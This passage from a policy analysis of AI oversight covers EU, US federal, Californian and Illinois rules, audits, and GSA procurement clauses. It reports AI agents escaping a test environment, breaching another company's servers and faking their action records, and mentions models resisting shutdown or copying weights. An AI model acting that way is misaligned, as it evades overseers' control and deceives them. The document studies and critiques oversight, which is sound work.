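The Commission also gets help deciding where to look from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, established on June 1, 2026. The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if a model presents a concrete, identifiable EU-wide risk. The Next Web reports that such an alert activates the Commission's investigative powers. A third of the members, or 20 people, can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider. At least 80 percent of the members must come from the EU or closely associated European countries,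 with no more than three from any one country.

The panel could help with problems that don't show up in a developer's own reports, such as a safeguard that researchers have bypassed. But its members can only warn about dangers they know of, and they can more easily spot a flaw in a public model than in one that a developer uses only internally.

### Internal research models

Stijn Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, argues that the EU's AI Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before a product reaches the market. If he is right, the EU's rules could miss incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, in which most of the agents ran on an internal research model.

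Article 2 of the Act supports him, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a company places a model on the market. A model that never leaves the company would therefore usually be exempt, however dangerous it was.

However, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI meant its test to be isolated, but the agents reached a real company's servers, and a court would have to decide whether that changes the legal category. Article 55 also requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from the model's development, sale or use. Once a company puts a model on the EU market, the Commission has a good argument for asking how the model behaved during training. Some of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released. Huijts is therefore probably right about a model that stays in the laboratory,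 but his argument is weaker for one that goes on sale.

SB 53 covers internal models more clearly. A large developer's framework must address the risks of using them, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and the company must send the state regular summaries. OpenAI still sees a gap, and in August it asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could break through another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI's own agents had done this before it made the request.

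### Federal and British testing

The main federal testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that five leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to give CAISI their models before release, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. It tests mainly for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its access depends on these voluntary agreements, and Congress has not given it permanent legal standing.

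In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented a new executive order. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, the center continued to evaluate models internally, so government officials could still learn from its work but researchers and customers could not.

The order President Trump signed on June 2 created a second route for federal review. Developers may submit a model for evaluation, and if officials designate it a "covered frontier model", the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that an earlier draft set this period at 90 days. The threshold for designation is a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. Tom's Hardware's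 *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models on them and attackers could learn from them. Secrecy about the review process is harder to justify. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalized its framework for these reviews in August and had still not released it in September. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against relying on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence" in such high-stakes matters. The government could publish which models it has reviewed, how long each review took and which broad categories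 of risk it covered without revealing the test questions.

Six companies joined the White House Accord in September. Each promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of its board. The accord adds no government inspection. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the agreement is not legally binding, carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance.

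In October, Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" with 120 days to review AI risks and existing law. Counted from his appointment, the deadline falls around the start of February 2027. According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Clayton thinks consumer-protection and product-liability laws can already handle harm from AI. Representative Lori Trahan, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, objects that no federal agency "has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong". The laws Clayton cites mostly operate after the harm and don't let an official examine a dangerous model before its release, though he may be right that victims can sue and agencies can investigate.

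Like CAISI, the UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department and has no statutory power to demand access to a model. It has been freer than CAISI to publish its results, but a developer could still refuse to take part in its tests.

### California's suit against OpenAI

A state can also demand evidence after something has gone wrong. California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI around the start of October. His office said it was asking about cybersecurity incidents and risks more broadly (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

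Bonta's complaint describes OpenAI's response to the subpoena as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The complaint suggests that, even under subpoena, OpenAI largely decided what the state saw. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed his office several times.

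Part of the case, like a disclosure law, depends on comparing what a company said with what it did. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. If a court finds that OpenAI made those assurances, the state can check them against the company's logs. His broader claim, that OpenAI created a public nuisance, requires the court to weigh the potential harm of unsafe testing against its social value, which is much closer to asking what a careful company would have done.

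Bonta says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew that its models were dangerous and that its test environment was flawed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His strongest support may be OpenAI's admission to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are self-reported incidents, not confirmed cyberattacks. They vary in seriousness, and OpenAI says it has found no other as severe as the one at Hugging Face.

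The fines may not amount to much. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

METR's investigators used at least that much in computing credits. The total could be much higher if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people a statement misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

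In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, a court order to change how the company tests its models could matter more than any money awarded. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho sees two possible benefits from the suit: a judge could order better monitoring and other safeguards, and discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. An order for better monitoring would need to be as precise as a good safety framework, because an order to "monitor agents adequately" would restart the argument about which safeguards are necessary.

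California has a financial reason to be cautious. The Los Angeles Times reports that industry-related venture capital, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but a settlement would be cheaper for both sides than a trial and could keep much of the evidence private. Other authorities may still pursue that evidence. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation, which could take years, and 15 other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack.

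## Required, licensed and voluntary private audits

A state can subpoena a developer's records after something has gone wrong. A yearly audit would let someone examine the same records beforehand, and a state without enough inspectors can require the developer to hire an auditor. Illinois will require this from 2028. California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate AI auditors but don't require developers to use them, and in November its Government Operations Agency proposed compulsory checks. At the federal level, six companies have promised to bring in outside auditors, and the sponsor of a House bill is adding audit requirements to it.

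### Compliance and adequacy

A compliance audit tests whether a developer followed its safety plan and the law. An adequacy audit tests whether the plan is good enough.

Suppose a developer's framework promises to run the novice trial before every release and to withhold any model that triples the novices' success rate. The rate rises from 15 to 35 percent, a factor of about 2.3, and the developer releases the model. A compliance auditor would check the dates and scores and pass the developer. An adequacy auditor would ask why the developer set the limit at triple. Under the higher of the two invented baselines used earlier, the permitted uplift was a factor of 1.5, so the developer could have kept its promise and still released a model that was too dangerous.

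METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how checking whether a company kept a promise differs from judging the substance of its report. Anthropic had promised to publish such reports and did, so an auditor who checked only that promise would have been satisfied. METR judged the report's argument and found that a survey of 16 employees was too weak to support it.

Compliance with a plan is easier to audit than the plan's adequacy. To check compliance, an auditor needs the plan, the records and some interviews, and two competent auditors should usually agree. To judge adequacy, an auditor also needs a view of how much risk is acceptable, and few laws specify how much.

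| | Illinois: SB 315 | California: AB 1405 and SB 813 | California's November proposals | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Nobody | Large frontier developers, throughout development and use | Six companies, by their own promise |
| Standard | The act, including the developer's own framework | State law, or methods the auditor proposes | The state's own safety standards | None in law |
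| Auditor | An independent party with "demonstrated competence" | Registered auditors and designated verification organizations | Licensed verification organizations, which the state might assign | An outside auditor or evaluator |
| Access | The act contains access rules | Whatever the client allows | Models, staff and information, as needed | Whatever the company allows |
| Who sees the result | The developer; the public gets a summary | The client | State regulators, unredacted | The company and its board |
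| After a failure | The attorney general can enforce the act | No automatic consequence | A court could halt further development | No penalty |
| Adequacy of the plan | Barely tested | Tested only if a client asks | Tested against the state's standards | Tested only if the company asks |

### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Its heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, the same threshold as in California's SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. Illinois's audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. A company that first passes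 $500 million in 2028 would qualify at the start of 2029 and would need an auditor from about April.

Law firms describe the audit differently. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor examines whether the developer complied with the act and assesses its internal controls, the procedures it uses to make sure it complies. One control might block any release until the test results are on file. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audits more broadly as "examining model risks and mitigations". Skadden's account is more specific, and Davis Wright Tremaine also describes an audit of compliance. Auditors will have to read the developer's risk assessments, because the act requires the developer to make them. They could object to a framework that omitted a required subject such as cybersecurity,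 but they would have much less basis for objecting to one that covered every subject badly.

The act is stricter about auditors' finances than about their skill. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and that the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The ban on financial interests could rule out Accenture, a business partner of Anthropic whose subsidiary became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, depending on how broadly Illinois interprets "financial interest".

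Auditors need "demonstrated competence", including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". These phrases leave a lot open, although Davis Wright Tremaine calls the competence requirements detailed. Accountants have generally accepted standards for checking financial statements, but AI evaluators still disagree about how to score a model that cheats. An accounting firm that recruited two safety researchers might qualify, and the developer would be the first to judge whether it did when hiring the firm.

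The developer must publish a "high-level summary" of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer could write that the auditor found no material breach without saying what the auditor couldn't see. Illinois could easily fix this by requiring each summary to state the audit's AI Assurance Level. The attorney general can act on a breach the auditor finds, but McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the act gives private citizens no right to sue.

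According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to build the expertise the law assumes. That is reasonable, although a yearly audit will be slow by the industry's standards. Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 and revised it four times between April and July. An auditor covering that year would have had to match each model release to the policy version then in force, and would have reported on some releases long after customers had the model.

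### California's register of auditors

California could have required audits before Illinois. *SB 1047*, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly compliance audits from January 2026 and let the attorney general see the unredacted reports. A later California bill, SB 53, lost its audit requirement before it passed.

The two laws that Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 regulate auditors rather than require audits. SB 813 states that it does not require anyone to undergo an audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating a model, and Mondaq confirms that AB 1405 doesn't either. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests otherwise.

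AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. To register, an auditor gives the state its contact details, its certifications, the laws it audits against, a description of its services and a written procedure that refers to recognized standards. The requirements Mondaq lists include no test of skill, so registration shows only that the auditor filed the right documents. Auditors must display their registration number in their advertising, and customers could easily mistake it for proof of competence.

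The rules on independence are firmer:

- An auditor can't take a job if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity.
- It can't evaluate its own earlier work.
- It can't assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the same company within the past 12 months.

The 12-month rule is a sensible compromise in a field where most people with the necessary skills have worked for a developer. Someone who ran a developer's biology tests could audit those tests 13 months after leaving. Shares in the old employer are not part of the rule, but the general ban on financial interests probably covers them.

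In each report, the auditor must describe the audit's limitations and state whether the company followed its internal safety standards. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so an investigator could later compare a favorable report with the evidence behind it. The Government Operations Agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

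The law covers only audits that assess the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A firm that checks whether a developer followed its SB 53 framework would probably have to register, but a team that tests whether a model can help with weapons, or investigates an incident as METR did at OpenAI, probably would not unless it also assessed those controls.

### Independent verification organizations

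SB 813 creates a second, voluntary tier above the register. The Government Operations Agency will designate some auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs), which must show expertise in assessing AI model risks and choosing the metrics and methods to do so. The enacted text, as published in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), directs the agency to consider each applicant's technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge developers market rates, but payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, and in doing so must consider misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses.

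IVOs could judge adequacy, but SB 813 gives them no standard for doing so. The June 2026 version of the bill would have created a state commission to write "advanced safety standards", including criteria for whether safeguards were adequate and whether a system had reached an appropriate level of risk, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Lawmakers dropped both the commission and the standards before the bill passed. Each applicant now proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so two designated IVOs could assess the same model by different measures and reach different conclusions, even though the state has approved the expertise of both.

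The act also gives IVOs no right of access to a model. An IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, its funding and governance changes, and updates to its application. It does not have to report what it found at any developer, so legislators may learn nothing about the models it assessed.

Nine days after signing both laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 in response to the summer's incidents. The order moved the deadline for publishing the IVO criteria from January 1, 2028 to May 1, 2027, and required the agency to open the auditor register during 2027. It also called for recommendations on placing IVOs in developers' offices and on a verified "kill switch". *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) traces the kill switch idea to the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

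### The liability shield that SB 813 lost

Developers need some reward for undergoing a voluntary audit, and an early version of SB 813 offered a large one. The bill originally covered how long occupational therapists must keep client records. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced that text with a plan under which private bodies would certify AI models and certified developers would get protection in court.

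Suppose an AI agent wipes a hospital's records and the hospital sues the developer for negligence. The effect of a certificate changed with each version of the bill:

1. In spring 2025, certification was an affirmative defense. The developer could show its certificate and win even if it had been careless, although Pillsbury's *California SB813 AI development certification* notes an exception for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) called this "civil immunity".
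2. A later version replaced the defense with a rebuttable presumption. The court would assume that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the hospital could try to prove that it hadn't.
3. By June 2026 the bill contained neither protection.
4. The enacted law states that an audit performed under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI.

The presumption offered less protection than it sounds, because people who sue for negligence normally have to prove carelessness anyway. Replacing the affirmative defense with the presumption therefore removed most of the protection.

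Commentators disagree about what remains. Mondaq says developers "may have some protection" if they have an audit, but acknowledges that the meaning of the clause is unclear. The enacted text supports only a weak version of this. SB 813 contains no immunity, presumption or cap on damages, so it is not a safe harbor, a rule that shields those who meet stated conditions from some or all liability. A developer can offer the audit as evidence of care, and the court decides how much weight it deserves. Courts generally treat compliance with industry standards similarly, so the clause may add little to existing law.

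It could also help the other side, because the clause makes the fact that an audit took place relevant, whatever the audit found. If the auditor had warned that the agent could delete records and the developer had ignored the warning, the hospital would want the jury to see the report. A developer that expects a bad report may therefore be safer in court without an audit.

The clause covers only audits "in accordance with a standard identified under this chapter". The agency must identify existing standards when it writes its criteria for IVOs, and no audit appears to qualify until it does.

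Removing the liability shield was probably right while the state had no standard for judging whether a plan was adequate. Under the first version, a developer with a weak plan and a lenient certifier could have blocked the hospital's claim entirely. But removing the shield also took away developers' main reason to seek certification voluntarily, and lawmakers did not make certification mandatory.

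### California's November recommendations

The proposals that Newsom released on November 18 would supply both the duty and the standard. They appear in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that the Government Operations Agency prepared with advice from four outside experts. The state would write minimum safety and security standards. Licensed IVOs would turn these into tests, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

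When the state sets the standard, checking whether a developer complies is largely the same as checking whether its plan is adequate, because a developer that follows too weak a plan breaks the law. This works only if the standard is specific. If it required "appropriate testing", auditors would again have to decide for themselves whether each plan was adequate.

Rob Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, points out that the burden of proof would fall on the developer. If it couldn't show that it complied, a court could make such proof a condition of further development. This would make an inconclusive audit much more serious. METR's estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress, for instance, had an interval that ran from below a doubling to above it. If a standard set the limit at a doubling, an auditor couldn't use that estimate to prove a breach, and a developer couldn't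 use it to prove compliance. A developer that had to prove compliance would then have to stop or measure better. Shifting the burden to developers therefore protects the public when tests are uncertain, but sometimes holds back a harmless model.

Several recommendations address auditors' dependence on developers. The state could revoke the license of an IVO that lacked independence or expertise. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would also consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that companies could no longer choose their own.

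The report also proposes funding CalCompute, a public cloud computing service, through a surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors. This looks like a mistake because the surcharge would add more to the price of a thorough audit than to that of a shallow one. A charge based on developers' revenue or computing power would be better.

State officials could order a model's shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate. Developers would also have to prepare their own shutdown plans and have independent evaluators check them. The checks would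 cover cases in which a model resists shutdown or copies its weights elsewhere, since an order to the developer can't recall a copy that has left its servers.

None of this was law in early December 2026, and legislators could not introduce bills until they returned on December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, wants trust to rest on "verification, not pinky promises" (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). Wiblin notes that Becerra endorsed standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers but did not mention the proposed cap on recursive self-improvement.

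An ordinary law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, when Illinois's audit duty begins. An urgency measure takes effect on signing but needs two-thirds of both houses. Democrats hold more than two-thirds, but only a few of them would have to object to block or weaken the measure. A law passed in a special session would need only a simple majority and would take effect about three months after the session ended. AVERI, the nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, has asked Newsom to call a special session or use the powers he already has. Wiblin expects developers that challenge a law in court to rely on free speech, due process and the limits on a state's power to regulate beyond its borders.

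### Congress and the White House

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is one of several proposals in Congress, and its wording is still changing. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the bill with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. Her new version would expand incident reporting and add audit and disclosure requirements for recursive self-improvement. It would override only state laws that are less strict.

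That last provision could be hard to apply. Illinois will audit everything in a developer's framework, but mainly for compliance. A federal audit of automated AI research might cover less but be more thorough, and a court would then have to decide which law was stricter.

The bill had not passed by December 1. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January, it will expire and Trahan would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, but they won't have the two-thirds majorities needed to override a possible veto by President Trump. In *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, Tam describes the administration's approach as largely voluntary and led by industry.

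The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is part of that approach. Its signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, each promised four layers of checking, from internal controls to an independent board committee.

This design is sound for catching mistakes that a company wants to catch, because an engineer who skips a test has to get past the controls, the internal team and the outsider. But the layers, like the safeguards in a safety case, add much less protection if they tend to fail together. If the chief executive wants a release and all four layers rely on information from the same managers, one omission could get past all of them.

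The Accord carries no penalties, so a signatory can narrow what outside evaluators check without breaking any law. OpenAI linked its November agreements with four evaluators to the Accord, but none of the evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI may therefore have kept its promise to use outside evaluators without an audit of its compliance or of its framework's adequacy.

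### Arguments about making audits mandatory

Voluntary audits attract the companies that need them least. A developer with good safeguards and tidy records has little to fear from an IVO, while one with poor safeguards and records can decline an audit without legal consequence in California. Customers might grow suspicious of a company that is never audited, but only if most of its competitors are. A legal duty to be audited removes the choice and gives accounting and testing firms a reason to train staff, because they can count on the work.

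There aren't yet enough evaluators to audit frontier developers well. METR has sent six people to Anthropic. At that scale, auditing five developers would take 30 people, more than METR's whole technical staff. Wiblin, who supports mandatory checks, agrees that the field can't yet audit every lab in depth. If the law requires an audit by a fixed date, developers will get whatever audits are available by then. Starting with the largest developers, as Illinois does, reduces the problem.

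Another objection is that nobody yet knows what the audits should test. Anthropic took roughly this position in 2024, when it expected testing to become a legal requirement but wanted years of trial and error first. By June 2026 it had changed its mind. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to airplanes and said the government should block unsafe releases. He wanted third parties to test models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

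The worry about false confidence would remain even with plenty of auditors. Suppose that 10 of 100 AI products have a serious hidden flaw, and that audits catch 4 of the 10 and never fail a sound product (all invented figures). The developers fix those 4, but the other 6 pass with their flaws. If customers respond to the pass by giving the products twice as many sensitive tasks, those 6 flaws do as much damage as 12 would have done before. The audits reduce the total damage only if customers' reliance rises by less than two-thirds.

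The result is worse if the flaw is in the safety plan and the auditor tests only compliance. The audit then catches none of the 10, and any extra reliance on a pass does only harm. Illinois's audits carry this risk because the public will see a short summary of a compliance check and may read it as a verdict on safety. The usual remedy is a disclaimer. SB 813 requires the agency to publish one saying that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI model, but few customers will read it.

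Anthropic's June 2026 framework would require large developers to give an independent evaluator their unredacted risk report, their most capable models and reasonable answers to questions. The evaluator would not issue a pass, which could be misread, but would publish a review of whether the report's information was adequate, its analysis rigorous and its redactions justified. The evaluator would also state any disagreement with the report's key claims. This would be an adequacy audit, and it closely resembles what METR had already done for Anthropic. The resemblance doesn't make the rule a bad one, but it means Anthropic already knew it could accept the rule it was proposing for everyone.

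A published disagreement still doesn't stop a release. The evaluator could call the evidence inadequate, as METR did, while the model stayed on sale. Amodei wanted the government to have the power to block a release, and an official using that power would need a threshold for unacceptable risk. The evaluator's review could inform that threshold, but the state would have to set it before the review arrived. Otherwise, the developer and the official would be arguing about a single model a few weeks before its release.

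## Safety conditions in government purchasing

An official who can't block a model's release can still refuse to buy the model. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for US federal agencies, made a set of standard conditions for buying AI mandatory on October 19, 2026. Earlier that year, the Pentagon used its position as a customer to press Anthropic to drop two limits on military use of its models.

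### How a purchasing condition works

Suppose a health agency wants to buy a chatbot but worries that it will give dangerous medical answers. The agency could proceed like this:

1. It puts a clause in its call for bids. The chatbot's filter must fail less than once in 1,000 attempts on a named test, and the seller must report any change to the model.
2. Each bidder supplies evidence, such as the records of 3,000 independent trials without a failure.
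3. The winner has to keep meeting the clause for the life of the contract, including after updates.
4. The agency inspects the chatbot, for example by running the test itself every month.
5. If the seller breaks the clause, the agency can suspend the service, end the contract or claim money back.

A seller that lies to the federal government also risks liability under the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. An employee who knows about the lie can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. The threat is much stronger when the seller's promise is specific. For example, if a seller reported 3,000 trials but ran only 300, its own records can prove the lie.

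A government can set such conditions without a new regulatory statute because it is only deciding what it will buy. GSA used a class deviation, an order that departs from its ordinary purchasing rules for a whole class of contracts. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) reports that a senior GSA official approved the deviation in a memo supporting a 2025 executive order on purchasing reform. For an earlier deviation on another subject, GSA (2025) cited as authority only an executive order, a White House budget office memo and existing regulations. GSA took about seven months to turn the first draft of its AI clause into a mandatory version, but it could also withdraw the clause quickly. FedScoop's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* reports that Palantir, which sells data software to the government, argued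 that GSA had no independent authority to make a government-wide rule.

A developer that sells nothing to the government can ignore these conditions, but existing sellers have less choice. National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* (2026), written about the first draft, explains that GSA adds new terms to its standing contracts through a mass modification. Sellers have 60 days to accept, and GSA can decline to extend the contract of a seller that doesn't. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* confirms that GSA will also use mass modifications for the final clause.

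A purchasing clause also covers only what the government buys. GSA's final clause generally excludes AI that a contractor uses for its own internal work, so a clause like this would not have applied to the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### GSA's clause

GSA's first draft of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, published in March 2026, would have given the government a license to use a seller's AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It would have barred the system from refusing requests because of the seller's or developer's "discretionary policies", but would not have required the developer to retrain the model or change its weights.

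Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* warned that this could override developers' safety guardrails, and that the draft did not define "discretionary policies". Suppose a developer has promised in its safety framework to put a biology filter on every version of its model, and a government laboratory asks a question that the filter blocks. The laboratory could call the filter a discretionary policy and demand its removal. The developer could reply that the filter is no longer discretionary because California's SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks. The draft gave no way to resolve this dispute.

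JD Supra's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) notes that GSA released this draft through the process it uses to update standing contracts and allowed very little time for comments. In June, GSA (2026) asked for comments on a revised draft before deciding whether to issue a deviation, make a formal rule or do both. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June draft scaled back the sweeping license and required the government to notify a seller and give it a chance to fix a problem before ending a contract for cause.

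GSA issued the final clause on September 28. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the clause applies when a large language model is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. The clause still overrides conflicting commercial terms, so a developer's usage limits may survive, but only where they don't conflict with it.

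### What an agency can check

Most of the final clause covers notices and data handling, which an agency can check against dates and records. The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists most of the deadlines in the table below, and FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* quotes other parts of the clause.

| Duty | Deadline or standard | Possible check |
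|---|---|---|
| Report an incident that may affect government data | 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates | Compare the report with the logs, which the seller must keep for 90 days |
| Report a material violation of the clause | 72 hours after "actual knowledge" | Look for internal messages showing when staff knew |
| Give notice before adding or replacing a model | 30 calendar days | Compare the notice with version records |
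| Report a change that materially weakens safeguards or performance | 7 calendar days | Repeat the same tests at regular intervals |
| Keep government data in agreed places | Throughout the contract | Inspect storage and access logs |
| Keep government data out of model training | Throughout, unless the contract allows it | Inspect the developer's training records |
| Make the model accurate and objective | "Reasonable efforts" | No agreed test |

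Some of these duties are easier to avoid than they look. The deadline for reporting a violation starts when the seller knows about it, so a seller that doesn't look for violations has less to report. The seller also makes the first judgment about whether a change "materially" weakens a safeguard. An agency can protect itself by testing the model on the day of purchase and repeating the test every month. If a filter fails on 2 of 1,000 requests in May and on 20 of the same 1,000 in June, and the seller has sent no notice, the agency has good reason to ask why.

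The clause gives the government a right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors of its choice. These are mostly black-box tests of the product with its filters on, so they test the filters more than the model.

For systems that work in several steps, sellers must provide a summary of the steps the system records. MeriTalk notes that the summary doesn't have to explain the model's internal reasoning. An agency could use the summary to see which files an agent opened before deleting something. But agents can fake such records, as some did in the Hugging Face attack, so an agency should prefer records that the agent can't alter.

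The government can suspend use of the model "at any time". The June draft had allowed suspension only until the seller fixed the performance problem. An agency can now act on a suspicion without proving a breach, which is useful in an emergency. But a seller can't know in advance what will lead to a suspension, so this power falls well short of a measurable safety duty. GSA also capped what a seller owes for removing its system after a termination for cause at 25 percent of the order's value.

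The clause is modest as a safety measure. The March draft did not require sellers to test for dangerous capabilities, publish a safety framework or hire an outside auditor, and law firms' summaries of the final clause mention no such requirements.

### "Unbiased" output

An executive order requires agencies to buy only AI models that follow "unbiased AI principles". GSA's March draft made these principles a contract term, requiring sellers to make commercial efforts to ensure that a model was truthful and was a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" that did not favor "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". The June draft removed the reference to diversity but still required neutrality. Mondaq reports that the June draft also barred sellers from introducing partisan bias through training data, system prompts or other settings.

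An agency can test truthfulness on factual questions with an answer key. Neutrality is much harder to test because the people writing the key may disagree. Suppose a model answers that a tax cut raised growth and widened the deficit. One official may find this balanced, while another thinks it gives too much weight to the deficit. The March draft set no measure or threshold for neutrality and allowed the government to keep its benchmarks secret, so a seller couldn't run the government's test before signing the contract.

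Palantir objected that it would bear all the risk if an official decided a model was biased. Four civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that the requirements were not technically feasible and would make models less accurate. They also feared that an administration of either party could use the terms against political views it disliked.

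GSA cut most of this language. In the final clause, it asks sellers for "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and it requires the model to admit uncertainty. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, who welcomed the changes. She said they reflect how unworkable the requirement was "both technically and contractually", and that GSA could do only so much while the executive order stands.

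The clause keeps some of the old language. Sellers must still document, on request, how they test for the "unbiased AI principles", although it no longer lists those principles. The government may also check a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, said she doesn't know exactly what that means, and worries that officials could use it as a reason not to work with a company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology thinks the shorter clause leaves less room for political misuse. He is probably right, but officials can suspend a model at any time without showing that its answers broke a rule.

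### Resellers and open-weight models

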